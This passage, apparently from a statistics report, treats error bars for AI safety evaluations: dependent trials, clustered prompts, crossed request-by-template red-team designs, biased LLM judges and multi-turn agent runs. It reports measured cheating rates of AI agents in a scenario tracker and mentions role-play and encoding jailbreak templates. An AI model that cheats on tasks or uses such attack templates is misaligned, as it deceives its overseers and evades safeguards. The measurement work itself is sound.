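The constants also matter in the first α-mixing row. The entry there is 100, but it comes from Modha and Masry's theorem, under which the chain's 10,000 trials count as only 11 independent ones.

The entry n/(log n)² has a different problem, an inflated variance term. In the underlying inequality by Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio, as in a similar one in *On Statistical Inference for High-Dimensional Binary Time Series* (2025), only the range term contains (log n)². Hang and colleagues apply the factor to the whole denominator to get a single effective number, which raises the variance term for the two-state chain from 19s² to about 254s². The simpler form is useful for proving how fast a learning method converges,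 but an evaluator should use the original inequality.

### Why rare failures depend on the range term

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a small failure rate p to within an error of ε = p. This is a modest goal, since it only separates a rate of 0.1% from one above 0.2%. For independent trials, the two terms of the denominator in Bernstein's inequality are then about 2p and 2p/3, so the variance term is three times as large as the range term.

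In the second inequality of Merlevède and colleagues for α-mixing sequences, the variance term is p times the variance inflation, the factor by which dependence increases the variance of the average. In the two-state chain this is 19p. The range term is p(log n)², or about 85p with 10,000 trials. This is more than four times the variance term, and the ratio doesn't depend on how rare failures are. The unspecified constant C multiplies the whole exponent, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

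The variance term dominates only if the inflation exceeds 85. In a two-state chain this requires λ above about 0.977, so failure runs average more than 43 trials. With a million trials, the inflation threshold rises to 191. Which term dominates also depends on the evaluator's desired precision, ε. With λ = 0.9, the two terms are equal when ε is 0.22p, so the variance version is a better guide for measuring a 1% rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

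For Markov chains, a single factor of log n is enough, so the range term would be about 9p, less than the variance term of 19p.

All the constants in the spectral-gap bound are known, so we can use it to calculate the difference between the two quantities. Jiang, Sun and Fan (2018), in *Bernstein's Inequality for General Markov Chains*, prove that their variance factor, (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), is the smallest possible. Their proof uses a chain that either stays in its current state or draws a fresh one, as our two-state chain does. In the variance term, 10,000 trials therefore count as 526 independent ones, the same number the variance version gives. The range factor is 5/(1 − λ), or 50, compared with 1/3 for independent trials, so in the range term the same 10,000 trials count as only 67.

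At ε = p, the range term in this bound is 5/(1 + λ) times the variance term, so it is at least 2.5 times as large for every positive λ. With both terms included, 10,000 dependent trials are worth about 193 independent ones.

Suppose the true rate is 1% and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the measured rate will be below 2%. Bernstein's inequality requires about 800 independent trials. The bound of Jiang and colleagues requires about 41,000 trials of the two-state chain. Calculating directly with the chain's transition probabilities reduces this to about 16,300. That is about 20 times the number of independent trials, close to the variance inflation of 19. Most of the trials that the range term adds for this chain therefore come from using a general bound.

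### Putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula

An analyst with 100 failures in 10,000 trials and an effective sample size of 526 may treat the data as 5.26 failures in 526 trials and compute a binomial confidence interval. Software can compute the interval even though 5.26 isn't a whole number. The interval is often reasonable, but no theorem guarantees its coverage.

The variance of the failure count depends only on correlations between pairs of trials, but the probability of an extreme count also depends on how larger groups of trials behave together. Two processes with the same pairwise correlations can therefore have different probabilities of an extreme count, so matching the variance doesn't make the failure count binomial.

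The heuristic can be wrong in either direction. For the two-state chain with zero failures, it gives a bound of 3/526, or 0.57%. The direct calculation in the section on blocks gave 0.3%, so the heuristic is too cautious here.

Suppose a provider picks one of two model versions at random and uses it for the whole evaluation. With 90% probability it picks a version that fails in 2% of trials, and otherwise one that never fails. The failure rate over both versions is 1.8%. The correlation between any two trials is only 0.002, but it doesn't shrink as the trials get further apart, so 10,000 trials have an effective sample size of 468. If the log has no failures, the heuristic gives an upper bound of 0.64%, about a third of the true rate. One evaluation in ten has no failures because the provider picked the version that never fails, so the nominal 95% bound fails at least 10% of the time even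 when the analyst knows the correlation exactly.

The heuristic is safer when the observed failures come from many separate prompts or bursts, because the distribution of the total is then closer to normal and the variance determines most of its shape. The two-state chain produces only about ten bursts in 10,000 trials.

### When dependence costs little in the leading term

The leading term of an error bar shrinks as 1/√n and determines the bar's width when n is large. Many older learning results divide the sample size in this term by the block length. Ziemann and colleagues call this sample size deflation and show when we can avoid it.

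They study predictors fitted by least squares to stationary β-mixing data. For a model with d parameters, the leading part of the squared error is proportional to the product of (d + log(1/δ))/n and the variance of the suitably scaled noise, including its covariances over time. The mixing rate directly affects only terms that shrink faster as n grows. Estimating a failure rate is the simplest case, in which the model always predicts the same number and d is 1. The variance version of the effective sample size therefore determines the error when the log is long enough.

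For predictors in general, the theorem also requires that a predictor with a small average squared error not have huge errors on rare inputs. Without this condition, the block length can reappear in the leading term when the analysis has to cover many predictors at once. An evaluator who estimates a single failure rate doesn't have this problem.

The remaining difficulty is how long the log must be. Ziemann and colleagues show that, when the data are independent, using blocks of length k barely weakens the bound as long as the error probability δ isn't much smaller than exp(−ns²/(B²k)). For 0/1 outcomes with rare failures, the expected number of failures should therefore be at least about k·log(1/δ). With blocks of 56 trials and 95% confidence, that is about 170 failures, which requires about 17,000 trials at a failure rate of 1% and 1.7 million at 0.01%. These figures are only order-of-magnitude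 guides, but evaluations of rare failures will seldom have enough trials to meet them.

Later work makes the leading term computable from data, as in the empirical bounds of Mirzaei and colleagues. (They also use "effective sample size" for the number of blocks in each set, n/(2τ).)

Yuan (2025), in *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only*, objects that such bounds require known mixing coefficients and have larger leading terms than necessary. The paper gives intervals whose leading term approaches the one in Bernstein's inequality with the true long-run variance. It does this mainly by splitting the error probability unevenly. In the basic theorem, only α/√n of the allowed error α (0.0005 for α = 0.05 and n = 10,000 observations) goes to the possibility that the estimated variance is too low. An equal split, as in earlier bounds of this kind, would make the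 leading term larger no matter how many observations there were.

Yuan's results cover some sequences that aren't even α-mixing, and for one of the paper's two classes the interval formula contains no dependence coefficient. The evaluator must still assume something about dependence, because the sharp leading term requires the coefficients to fall fast enough for certain sums to be finite.

In simulations of forecasting errors with 3,000 to 10,000 observations, both the full bound and its leading term alone held in more than 95% of samples in all four designs. Rare failures would be a harder test, because a log with ten bursts of failures gives only a rough estimate of the variance.

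## Repeated runs and shared prompts

When the estimand covers a whole population of prompts, runs of the same prompt are dependent because they share that prompt's failure rate pᵢ. Suppose the evaluator draws K prompts independently from the population and runs each one m times, and that runs of the same prompt are independent given pᵢ.

The variance of a single trial then has two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)].$$

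Var(pᵢ) is the variance from differences between prompts, and the other term is the variance from randomness between runs of the same prompt. The intraclass correlation ρ is Var(pᵢ) divided by the total variance. It is 0 if all prompts have the same failure rate, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never fails.

### Why runs of one prompt never mix

Draw one prompt at random and run it forever. Runs t and t + k both fail with probability E[pᵢ²], which doesn't depend on the gap k. If the runs were independent, this probability would be p². The difference between the two is Var(pᵢ), so

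$$\alpha(k)\ge\operatorname{Var}(p_i)=\rho\,p(1-p)\quad\text{for every }k.$$

Unless all prompts have the same failure rate, α(k) does not converge to zero, so the sequence is not mixing in any of the three senses. The average outcome converges to pᵢ, not p, so extra runs only make the estimate of that one prompt's failure rate more precise.

Mixing coefficients also detect that runs of the same prompt share something permanent, but they are a poor measure of how much this affects the average. Suppose the prompts' failure rates are spread evenly between 0.9% and 1.1%. A long enough past reveals a prompt's exact rate, and so does a long enough future, so at every gap α is 1/4 and β is 1, their largest possible values. Yet ρ, which does measure the effect on the average, is only about 0.00003, and running each prompt 20 times inflates the variance by less than 0.1%.

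### A file of many prompts

In a results file with many prompts, by contrast, the dependence ends where the next prompt begins. In the worked example, the file sorted by prompt is 19-dependent, so β(20) is zero and the block argument works with τ = 20 and no penalty. For version A, with 100 failures and ρ = 0.5, Theorem 1 of Mirzaei and colleagues gives a 95% error bar of ±2.7 percentage points if we treat the variance as known.

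This result depends on the order of the rows. If the evaluator makes 20 passes through the prompts to check for drift, two runs of a prompt can be up to 9,500 rows apart. No block length then gives a useful bound, even though the outcomes could be the same.

Averaging the 20 outcomes of each prompt avoids the problem. The 500 averages are independent because the evaluator drew the prompts independently, and their order doesn't matter. Applying the ordinary Bernstein inequality to these averages, whose variance is 0.0052, gives ±1.4 points. That is about half the width of the block bound, mainly because we no longer split the data into odd and even blocks. This method also works however the runs of one prompt depend on each other. If a cache returned the same response 20 times, the averages would vary more but would still be independent.

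In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the case for treating the item, not the run, as the unit of analysis. They trace one version of this argument to Stuart Hurlbert, who called pooling repeated measurements from one experimental unit "sacrificial pseudoreplication".

### How strongly repeated runs correlate

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured ρ for coding tasks. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, using two prompt templates and five runs for each pairing of problem and template. LeetCode's automatic judge marked each of the 15,840 programs pass or fail. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which allows a little randomness.

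Excluding two models whose settings differed from the rest, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. The correlation was high because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

Pooling all 495 runs of a model under one template into a binomial interval gives the wrong width for either estimand. The pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for performance on new problems. It was typically 1.96 times too wide for performance on these 99 problems, because it counts the differences between problems as random error. With m runs per problem, the model above predicts factors of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) and 1/√(1 − ρ), which come to 1.99 and 1.98 at the median ρ. In version A, the same formulas give 3.2 and 1.4.

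Because of the 1/ρ limit, even unlimited repeats of each problem would narrow the error bar for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with a single run. Using intervals that allow for clustering, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking at the 95% level. Didenko and colleagues cite another study in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

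Repetition can still be worth paying for if new prompts are expensive. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise design runs each problem

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a new problem}}{\text{cost of one run}}}$$

times. With ρ = 0.5, as in version A, 20 runs per prompt would be the best choice only if writing and checking a new prompt cost 400 times as much as running one.

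These correlations may not apply to safety tests. A higher temperature makes runs of the same prompt vary more, which would usually lower ρ, and a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would also have a lower ρ. But ρ can be estimated from few runs when both outcomes are common. In the coding data, estimates from two or three runs on half of the problems were within about 0.1, on average, of the correlation in the other half. The estimate is much less reliable when failures are rare, and in version A it could depend on just ten prompts.

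Zhou and colleagues also assume that runs are independent given the problem. Caching would violate this, and they had no way to check for it. If some of the five responses were copies, the true ρ would be lower than the measured one.

### When no prompt fails

In version B none of the 10,000 trials fails. A prompt with failure rate pᵢ passes all m runs with probability (1 − pᵢ)^m, which is at most 1 − pᵢ. Averaged over the population, the chance that a random prompt passes every run is therefore at most 1 − p. The prompts are independent, so

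$$P(\text{no failures})\le(1-p)^K.$$

This is the zero-failure argument with K prompts in place of n trials, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/K. For K = 500 the bound is 0.6%, no matter how many times we run each prompt. The two sides of the inequality are equal when every prompt either always fails or never fails, because the 19 extra runs of each prompt then add no information. We can't improve on 3/K without an assumption that rules out such prompts.

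An assumed value of ρ is one way to do so. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the rates pᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. But many other distributions have the same p and ρ. If failures are much rarer than ρ, the one most likely to produce a clean result has a small group of prompts that all fail at rate ρ, while the rest never fail. (To prove this, weight each prompt by its failure rate. The weighted average of the rates is then about ρ, and Jensen's inequality gives the result.) The upper bound in this case is about

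$$\frac{3\rho}{K\left[1-(1-\rho)^m\right]}.$$

For version B, the 95% upper bounds on the failure rate are:

| Assumed ρ | Beta-binomial | Worst distribution with this ρ | 3 divided by the effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.055% | 0.068% | 0.087% |
| 0.5 | 0.17% | 0.30% | 0.31% |
| 0.95 | 0.51% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 1 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.60% |

Kaur calls the effective-sample-size method a first-order heuristic and the beta-binomial the principled route, but the heuristic is safer for a log without failures. At ρ = 0.5, the beta-binomial bound is only a little over half of the worst case, because a beta distribution with that ρ includes many prompts with tiny but positive failure rates, and twenty runs are fairly likely to reveal some of those failures. The data don't support a beta distribution over any other shape. The heuristic does need many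 independent prompts, and it fails when a single choice, such as the provider's choice of model version, affects every trial.

We also can't use a log without failures to choose a row of the table. The usual estimate of ρ divides the variance between prompts by the total variance, and here both are zero. We can't estimate ρ from the likelihood either. If p is zero, a log without failures is certain whatever ρ is, so the data fit every value of ρ equally well. If p is positive, a higher ρ usually makes such a log more likely, so we can never use it to rule out the worst case.

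An evaluator could use an estimate of ρ from an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed. This helps only if ρ is well below the values found for coding tasks. At ρ = 0.95, the bound is nearly the same as with no assumption about ρ. The new model's remaining failures may also differ in kind from the old one's. I would therefore use 3/K unless there is strong evidence for a low ρ.

K must be the number of independent draws, and many benchmarks have fewer independent draws than prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25 paraphrases with ρ = 0.1, which reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, the heuristic would raise the zero-failure bound from 0.57% to about 2%. Without a value for ρ, only the 21 or so families can be counted as independent draws, and the bound is about 13%.

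### Crossed designs and Janson's bound

Clusters can also overlap. Red-teamers often combine every harmful request with every attack template in a set, such as a role-play story or an encoding trick. Each trial then shares its request with some trials and its template with others, so no single way of grouping the trials gives independent clusters.

Svante Janson published a bound for this situation in 2004. It uses a graph with one point per trial and a link between any two trials that share something. The bound requires any two groups of trials with no links between them to be independent. We colour the points so that linked trials never have the same colour. Trials of one colour are then independent, so the usual exponential bound applies to each colour. Because the exponential function is convex, we can combine these bounds without knowing how the colours depend on each other.

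If χ is the smallest number of colours that works, the average of n trials with 0/1 outcomes errs by at least ε in a given direction with probability at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{\chi}\right).$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality with n/χ in place of n. (Janson uses the fractional chromatic number, which lets a trial divide its weight among several colours and can be smaller than χ. The two are equal in the examples below.) Janson also proved a version that uses the variance:

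$$\exp\left(-\frac{8n\varepsilon^2}{25\chi\,(s^2+B\varepsilon/3)}\right).$$

In the worked example, the 20 runs of a prompt all need different colours, and 20 colours are enough, with one for the first run of every prompt, one for the second, and so on. The 10,000 trials therefore count as 500. For version A, the variance version of the bound gives an error bar of ±1.9 points, which is wider than the ±1.4 from prompt averages but narrower than the block bound. It does not depend on the order of the rows.

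Suppose the evaluator combines 500 prompts with 20 attack templates and runs each combination once, again giving 10,000 trials. A set in which no two trials share a prompt or a template can have at most 20 members, one per template, so covering all 10,000 trials takes at least 500 colours. That many is enough, because the evaluator can number the prompts and templates consecutively and colour each trial by the sum of its two numbers modulo 500. The trials therefore count as only 20 independent observations. Hoeffding's version gives an error bar of ±30 points, and the variance version gives ±22 at version A's failure rate of 1%.

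These bounds are so wide because they must hold even if the template alone decides the outcome. If some templates break the model on every prompt and the others never do, then 10,000 trials contain only 20 observations. If no trial breaks the model, we can apply the zero-failure argument to any 20 trials that share no prompt or template. The upper bound is 13.9%, because if 13.9% of all possible templates always broke the model, a random draw of 20 would miss them all 5% of the time.

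The truth will usually be less extreme. Suppose prompts account for 50% of the variance of an outcome, templates for 5%, and the remaining 45% is specific to the trial. Compared with a single trial, the variance of the average is then

$$\frac{0.50}{500}+\frac{0.05}{20}+\frac{0.45}{10{,}000}\approx0.0035,$$

so the 10,000 trials are worth about 280 independent ones. The templates contribute more than twice as much to the error as the prompts do, even though they explain only a tenth as much of the variance, because there are so few of them. Adding prompts would never raise the effective sample size above 20/0.05 = 400.

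If templates are easy to produce, drawing a new one for each prompt is much more efficient. If each of 500 trials uses its own independently drawn prompt and template, the trials count as 500 observations, while the 10,000 crossed trials count as 20 in the worst case.

The problem also disappears if the evaluator wants to estimate the failure rate under these 20 templates and no others. The templates are then fixed, only the prompts are random, and averages over each prompt's 20 trials are independent again. According to Didenko and colleagues, the econometrician Alberto Abadie and co-authors reach the same conclusion more generally: whether to adjust for clusters depends on how the researcher sampled the data and assigned treatments, and correlation within clusters is not enough to settle it. A fixed list of templates is a reasonable choice for comparing two models, but it can't support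 a claim about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### A judge shared by every trial

Most evaluations use a language model to judge whether a response counts as a failure. If we treat the judge as a random draw from the judges that the evaluator could have used, all the trials depend on one another because they share the same judge. The colouring then needs n colours, and Janson's bound treats the whole evaluation as a single observation. Treating the judge's errors as a bias is usually more helpful.

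For example, suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the judge misses 20% of failures and flags 0.5% of harmless responses. The expected measured rate is 0.8% + 0.5%, or about 1.3%. More trials would narrow the error bar around 1.3% until it eventually excluded the true rate. The same judge would also weaken the bound for version B from 0.6% to 0.75%, because the 0.6% would cover only failures the judge can detect, and dividing by 0.8 extends it to all failures.

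Asking the same judge again does little to reduce these errors. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to 250 reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated every item ten times under each of three prompts, at temperature 0.7. On the benchmark where half of the answers were correct, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

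They also tested a standard statistical model that estimates a judge's error rates from repeated ratings, assuming the ratings are independent given the correct label. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and benchmark, the model's 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers did not contain the value calculated from human labels. A beta-binomial version, which allows for correlation between ratings, raised coverage to 90% on the balanced benchmark, still below the nominal 95%.

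Using several different judges helps more, but their errors are correlated too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent votes.

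All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time. The test is harder than most decisions about harm because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Clear-cut cases should produce fewer shared errors, but these results are still a reason not to treat a unanimous label as the truth.

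Human labels for a random sample of responses can reveal the bias, but this takes many labels when failures are rare. If reviewers check 500 responses that the judge passed, each from a different prompt, and find no missed failures, up to 0.6% of the passed responses could still be failures, which is as large as the zero-failure bound for version B.

### Two published results

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur re-examined, reports that four of 328 prompts failed, but not how many harmful responses there were in total across the five samples per prompt. The random-prompt model still bounds the failure rate per response if we assume that one harmful sample was enough for a prompt to count as failing.

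A random prompt produces at least one harmful response in five samples with probability q, and a single sample is harmful with probability p. Since q is at least p and at most 5p, p lies between q/5 and q. The 95% interval for q is 0.33% to 3.09%, so p is between about 0.07% and 3.09%. This holds for any ρ, but it assumes that the 328 prompts are independent draws.

One of the four prompts produced harmful responses in about half of its samples, so two or three times, and each of the others did so between one and five times. The total is therefore between 5 and 18 of the 1,640 responses, or 0.3% to 1.1%. Anthropic could have given the exact number by publishing one more count. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none that described how the trials depended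 on each other.

The cheating rates in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are harder to analyse because the total number of runs across the 25 scenarios is unclear. Faisal reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant runs five times, but not how many variants each scenario has. If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% fits this, but GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% do not. Some scenarios therefore probably have more than one variant, which would put the total above 125 runs per model.

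For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. A simple calculation that assumes about 140 independent runs would give an interval of the same width. If Gray Swan ran the model several hundred times, the interval probably already allows for some clustering.

There are only 25 scenarios, however many times each is run. If we treat them as independent draws from the tasks that agents might face, a model that never cheated in any run could still have a cheating rate of up to 11% on new tasks. If scenarios in the same environment share weaknesses, the effective sample size falls to 11, the number of environments, and the limit rises to 24%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate could come from a single scenario in which it cheated in a fifth of its runs. In that case, it could sometimes cheat in up to 18% of all possible scenarios.

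With so few clusters, the usual error bars also tend to be too narrow. Didenko and colleagues report that the customary minimum is about 50 clusters, and that with 11 to 20, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all the models are tested on the same scenarios. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and the 62.8% that Faisal reports for Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be explained by Gray Swan's choice of 25 scenarios. But a different set could easily reverse the order of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, whose rates are 0.8% and 1.1%.

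## Multi-turn conversations, agent runs and adaptive attacks

Averaging the 20 runs of each prompt worked because the 500 prompts were independent. A single long conversation or agent run has no independent groups to average over. But its turns are ordered in time, as mixing theory assumes, so a mixing bound would be most useful here if its conditions held.

Some theoretical work assumes those conditions hold. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (Majumdar, 2026) studies agents that choose among thousands of tools. It assumes that the data from their runs mix fast enough, or satisfy a similar condition, for averages over many steps to stabilize. The paper doesn't test this assumption on any agent.

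### Turns are not stationary

Before each reply, a language model processes the conversation so far, up to the limit of its context window (the amount of text it can process at once). While the first message remains in that window, it is as available at turn 200 as at turn 2. Its influence may fade, because old text can have little effect on the model's replies, but the model's design doesn't guarantee the fading that mixing requires.

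Stationarity fails more clearly. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, tested eight models in 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps. At each step the agent could keep waiting for a larger reward or take a small one, which ended the run and counted as a failure. The failure rate was 6.2% at the start and 17.6% by the end. If the initial failures all came at the first step, the other 19 steps had an average risk of only about 0.7% each.

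The pattern also depended on the model. For some models the risk per step was roughly flat, for others it was highest early on, and for others it had two peaks. Agents also cited impulse or craving more often when explaining early failures, in 42.6% of explanations in the first six steps compared with 16.0% in the last six.

The risk of failure can fall over time even if the agent isn't becoming safer, because runs that are fragile from the start fail first and leave the sturdier ones. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) also found that risk changes during a conversation, and that abrupt shifts in what the user says are especially dangerous. The failure rate at turn 15 therefore depends on which runs get that far and on what the user writes there.

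### A failure that persists

Suppose an agent behaves well at first but has a 0.002 chance at each turn of starting to fail. After its first failure, it fails at every later turn, perhaps because it keeps following a bad plan.

A run of 1,000 turns then has no failures with probability 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%. In 18% of runs, more than 90% of the turns fail. The average share of failing turns is 57%, but the share in a single run typically differs from that average by about 33 percentage points. If the turns were independent, the typical difference would be 1.6 points. By the variance definition, the 1,000 turns have an effective sample size of about 2.2.

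An analyst who treats the turns of a clean run as independent gets a zero-failure bound of 0.3%, far below the average of 57%. One run in seven or eight would produce this bound.

A longer run doesn't help, because it changes the quantity being estimated:

| Turns in the run | Chance of no failure | Average share of failing turns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 57% |
| 10,000 | about 2 in a billion | 95% |

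This process mixes because after enough turns nearly every run is failing, whatever its past, so past and future become almost independent. The coefficient α(k) is at most 0.25 × 0.998^k and β(k) is twice that, but both take about 350 turns to halve. If we cut 1,000 turns into four blocks of 250, with two in each set, the block argument's penalty is about 0.6, and any penalty above 0.05 rules out a 95% error bar.

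A process with two permanent states does not mix. Suppose that at each turn the agent also has a 0.002 chance of settling into refusing every unsafe action for the rest of the run. Half of all runs then end up always failing and half never failing. The agent's behavior by turn 5,000 almost completely determines its behavior at turn 50,000, and α stays at its maximum of 0.25 however large the gap between turns.

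The chance of starting to fail is 0.002 per turn, regardless of run length. One run contains at most one such start, so it gives a poor estimate of this chance. With 100 runs of 1,000 turns, the evaluator would see about 86 starts and could estimate the chance to within roughly 11%. This calculation assumes the risk is the same at every turn, which Bogdanov and colleagues' results make doubtful for many models.

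### When mixing is plausible

If an agent starts again from an empty context every 50 turns and keeps no notes, files or other memory, the stretches between resets are independent. Each stretch is then a complete run, so the evaluator can analyse the stretches without a mixing theorem. If the agent passes a summary of its work to the next stretch, a bad plan can carry over in the summary and make the stretches dependent.

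Bounded memory is a weaker reason to expect mixing. An agent that reads only its last ten turns can still preserve information for much longer by repeating it, for example by restating its plan in every reply. If the model samples its words at random and every word has a nonzero probability, the agent will eventually abandon any plan. Bradley's theorem on finite Markov chains then implies geometric mixing, provided that the agent's surroundings also have finitely many states and none of them is permanent. However, the theorem gives no rate, so mixing could take a billion turns.

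Mixing is most believable for long monitored streams, such as all the requests that a deployed model receives over several months. Most neighbouring requests come from different users in separate conversations. The remaining dependence comes from causes such as a newly popular attack or a busy server, and it could plausibly fade over days or weeks. To support the mixing assumption, an operator could show that the model version stayed fixed and that the failure rate returned to its usual level after each burst of failures. The operator would need to observe several such bursts, and a permanent change in what users ask would still break stationarity.

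The best way to test whether past events lose their influence on an agent would be to start many new continuations from each of two very different histories, one with a failure and one without. If the influence fades, the failure rates of the two groups should converge as the continuations get longer.

Such an experiment can reveal long memory, but it can't confirm that the coefficients are as small as the bounds require. With 1,000 continuations from each of two histories and a failure rate of 4%, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, while the block argument for the two-state chain required β to be about 0.00005 at a gap of 56. To estimate a β that small, the evaluator would have to extrapolate from a curve fitted at much shorter gaps, and the result would cover only the histories tested. Instead of running 2,000 continuations, the evaluator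 could have started 2,000 separate runs.

### The complete run as the unit

If each run starts afresh, the runs can be independent even though the turns inside them are not. The evaluator gives each run one score, such as whether it contained any failure or what share of its turns failed. The ordinary Bernstein, Hoeffding and zero-failure bounds then apply with the number of runs as n. In the persistent-failure example, the average share of failed turns is 57%, and an estimate of it from 100 runs of 1,000 turns has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points.

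Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, use this approach for systems that generate several answers to a question and keep the best one. Most of their paper assumes the answers are independent given the question. For agents that revise or reuse earlier answers, they treat complete trajectories as the independent units and allow any dependence within each one. Their result bounds the error at every trajectory length simultaneously, so a reader can choose a length after seeing the whole curve.

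The general version is expensive. With 500 trajectories, the terms that don't depend on the data already add up to at least ±19 points at 95% confidence. When the score is simply whether a run has failed yet, a tool that Sarkar and Baichoo use elsewhere in the paper does much better. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of an entire distribution curve, here the distribution of the turn at which a run first fails. With n independent runs, the error bar is

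$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at all turns at once. For 500 runs this is ±6.1 points, exactly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for one turn chosen in advance. The evaluator gets the whole curve at no extra cost, without assuming that the risk per turn is constant or that turns mix.

Scoring whole runs can also catch failures that turn-by-turn scoring misses. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which a filter approves every exchange but the exchanges are harmful in combination. Correcting for dependence cannot recover these failures if the scoring never counted them.

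The failure rate per run can be much higher than the rate per turn. In Bogdanov and colleagues' experiment, the average run lasted about 16.5 steps, so a failure rate of 17.6% per run corresponds to about 1% per step. A user who gives an agent a whole task faces the per-run rate. Evaluators should also report the limit on run length, since longer runs have more chances to fail.

Complete runs are not always independent either. In half of their test conditions, Bogdanov and colleagues let agents see what other agents had recently done. This had almost no effect on the failure rate, but 5.0% of the explanations for failures in those conditions cited other agents' behaviour. The safe choice there is to count each group of agents that could see each other as one unit.

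### Li's bound on causal influence

Li (2026), in *Matrix-Decoupled Concentration for Autoregressive Sequences*, tries to bound the behaviour of a single generated sequence without mixing coefficients. The sequence is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each pair of positions i < j, Li defines H(i, j) as the largest change in the probabilities for token j when token i changes and the other tokens before j stay the same. H(i, j) is a total variation distance, so it lies between 0 and 1.

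H contains only direct influence. Token 3 may also affect token 9 by changing token 5, so Li adds up all the indirect routes in the matrix

$$\Gamma = I + H + H^2 + \cdots = (I-H)^{-1}.$$

The vector c lists how much the final score can change when one token changes. The product Γc then bounds how far each newly generated token can move the expected final score. Applying Hoeffding's argument to these successive movements gives

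$$P\left(|f-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\lVert\Gamma c\rVert^2}\right),$$

where f is the score and ‖Γc‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Γc.

In a Markov chain, only neighbouring positions influence each other directly. In the two-state chain from earlier sections, that influence is 0.9, and 10,000 trials give an error bar of ±13.6 points. This is slightly narrower than the error bars from Samson's and Rio's bounds, but more than three times as wide as the ±4.0 points from the spectral gap bound. In the persistent-failure example, the direct influence is 0.998, and the error bar for 1,000 turns exceeds 100 points.

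Mixing bounds can apply even when every earlier token has some influence, provided the total influence of the distant past fades. Li therefore goes too far in objecting that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, violates the bounds' assumptions by creating dense dependence across the whole sequence. A weaker form of the objection is right, because nobody has shown that this fading happens in language models at a known rate.

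Li's own condition for language models is harder to defend. It requires the direct influences of all earlier tokens on any one token to add up to less than 1. Each influence is a maximum over every possible history, so nobody can compute it by enumeration, and tests on sampled histories give only lower bounds on it.

Those lower limits are enough to reject the condition for any capable model. If a history includes a request to repeat the tenth word, changing that word almost certainly changes the answer. The same is true of the twentieth word in a different history that includes a request to repeat it. Because H uses the worst history for each position separately, both influences are close to 1, and these two alone sum to nearly 2.

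Li suggests that sliding-window attention, in which each layer looks back only a fixed distance, satisfies the condition. A window limits how many tokens have direct influence within a layer, but it doesn't keep their total influence below 1, and stacked layers can pass information from further back than one window. The paper's numerical example assumes a total of 0.8 rather than measuring it in a language model.

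The main result for language models covers scores that depend only on the final token. If the score is 0 or 1 and total influence is at most a, the probability of an error of at least t is at most 2exp(−2t²(1 − a)²), whatever the length of the sequence. This bound is never below 2exp(−2), or about 0.27, because an error can't exceed 1. Hoeffding's inequality for a single observation gives a tighter bound, 2exp(−2t²), with no condition on influence. The result therefore adds nothing for a run scored once at the end, and only further independent runs can narrow the error bar. For future work, Li suggests using variances instead of worst-case ranges, averaging influence over likely histories, and extending the bound to dependence that doesn't run in one direction through time.

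### Freedman's inequality for adaptive attacks

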